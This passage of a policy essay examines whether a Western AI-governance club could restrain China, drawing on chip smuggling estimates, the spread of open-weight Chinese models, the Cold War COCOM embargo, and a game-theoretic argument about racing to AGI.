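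Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips, though Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the amount relatively small. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, later estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers deal in computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

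These numbers are small for a country that wants to run AI throughout its economy, but not compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett thinks a frontier model needs. China could probably gather enough chips for one such model, even though Huawei's are weaker. Chip controls can therefore make Chinese AI scarcer and more expensive, and may delay the strongest models, but they cannot ensure that China never builds a dangerous one.

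Open-weight models weaken a club in a different way. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was the top open-weight model on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). People in countries outside any AI agreement can now run it, and restricting chip sales does little to stop its spread because it needs so few chips.

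Although no treaty required it, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version scored 33%, so the new one is still much better at hacking, and users can train the published weights further to restore some of what Moonshot left out. A club could forbid companies on its own territory to offer such a model, but it could not recall copies of the weights.

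This affects even common safety standards. If the members' rules delayed their own models or made them more expensive, some customers would switch to a free Chinese one. The rules would not cover that model, so they could make the members' companies safer without making users safer.

### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

The closest precedent for denying technology to a rival is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, which began work in Paris in 1950. It operated without a treaty. The United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries, kept common lists of goods they would not sell to communist states, and any member could veto an exception. Washington had used Marshall Plan aid as leverage to secure this embargo.

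COCOM probably had its greatest effect on computers and microelectronics. Soviet industry could not freely buy Western machines or the tools to make them, and its computers stayed years behind. COCOM's share of the delay is uncertain, because central planning also held Soviet industry back and Soviet officials chose in the late 1960s to copy an IBM design that was already several years old. The embargo did not prevent the government's priority projects, such as the hydrogen bomb it tested in 1953 and the first satellite, which it launched in 1957. The Chinese government could similarly make one large AI project its priority and give it the best chips in the country.

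American governments often wanted the embargo to weaken the whole Soviet economy, while West Europeans, who had more trade to lose, preferred to ban only goods with a clear military use. After the Korean War began, COCOM applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957, and most other members followed.

In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. Around the same time, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

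In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that COCOM also worked better when the United States set an example with its own controls. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China is a recent parallel. The American government was to take a 25% cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Allies will find it hard to explain to their own companies why they must give up sales that Washington allows, and taxes, when American companies make them.

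An AI club would have some advantages over COCOM. It would have fewer suppliers to supervise, and a registry could track individual chips. But its members would trade far more with China than COCOM's members did with the Soviet Union, and several Pax Silica partners, such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, don't regard China as an enemy.

### Containment, or a way in

Chinese officials see these plans as an attempt to hold their country back. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that America is pursuing "technological hegemony", Stan reports. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei accepts that China's cooperation will eventually be needed, while proposing to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

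The ministry's objection is largely correct, although it treated one executive's essay as government policy. Any plan that uses the American lead to gain time requires China to stay behind. *2028* (Anthropic, 2026) makes this explicit by calling it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The purpose may be safety, but China would be kept behind without having any say in the rules.

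Exclusion could also make China less willing to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that a state should race because its rivals will. On this view, two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

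Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out the catastrophic risks that racing creates for everyone, including the winner. Suppose that each state's decision to race creates a danger that lowers both states' payoffs by 1.5. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 by holding back and only 2.5 by racing. If its rival races, the state gets −1.5 by holding back and −1 by racing, so it races too. Each state's best choice now depends on what it expects the other to do. If Chinese leaders think the club is slowing down only until it has secured a permanent lead, they have reason to race even if they take the danger seriously.

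Supporters of a club can reply that it need not exclude China forever. Belfield points out that current controls deny China advanced chips whatever it does, whereas a Secure Chips Agreement would let China get them if it met verified standards. The ozone treaty's trade clause worked the same way, since any state could escape it by joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China 29 years after the group's founding. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start in 1996, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the new group gave members no veto over each other's sales.

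In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that slows both countries. This differs from Amodei's advice to keep export controls firmly in place while seeking cooperation. If the controls will continue whatever China does, they give it no reason to agree.

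A club that wanted to offer China chips in exchange for restraint would have to do so fairly soon, because the offer is valuable only while China cannot make enough good chips itself. American chip controls have given it a strong reason to learn. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the supply would continue after they opened their data centres to inspectors. The United States loosened its controls in the winter of 2025–26 and announced new ones in November 2026, so Chinese leaders might reasonably want the chips before they let inspectors in.
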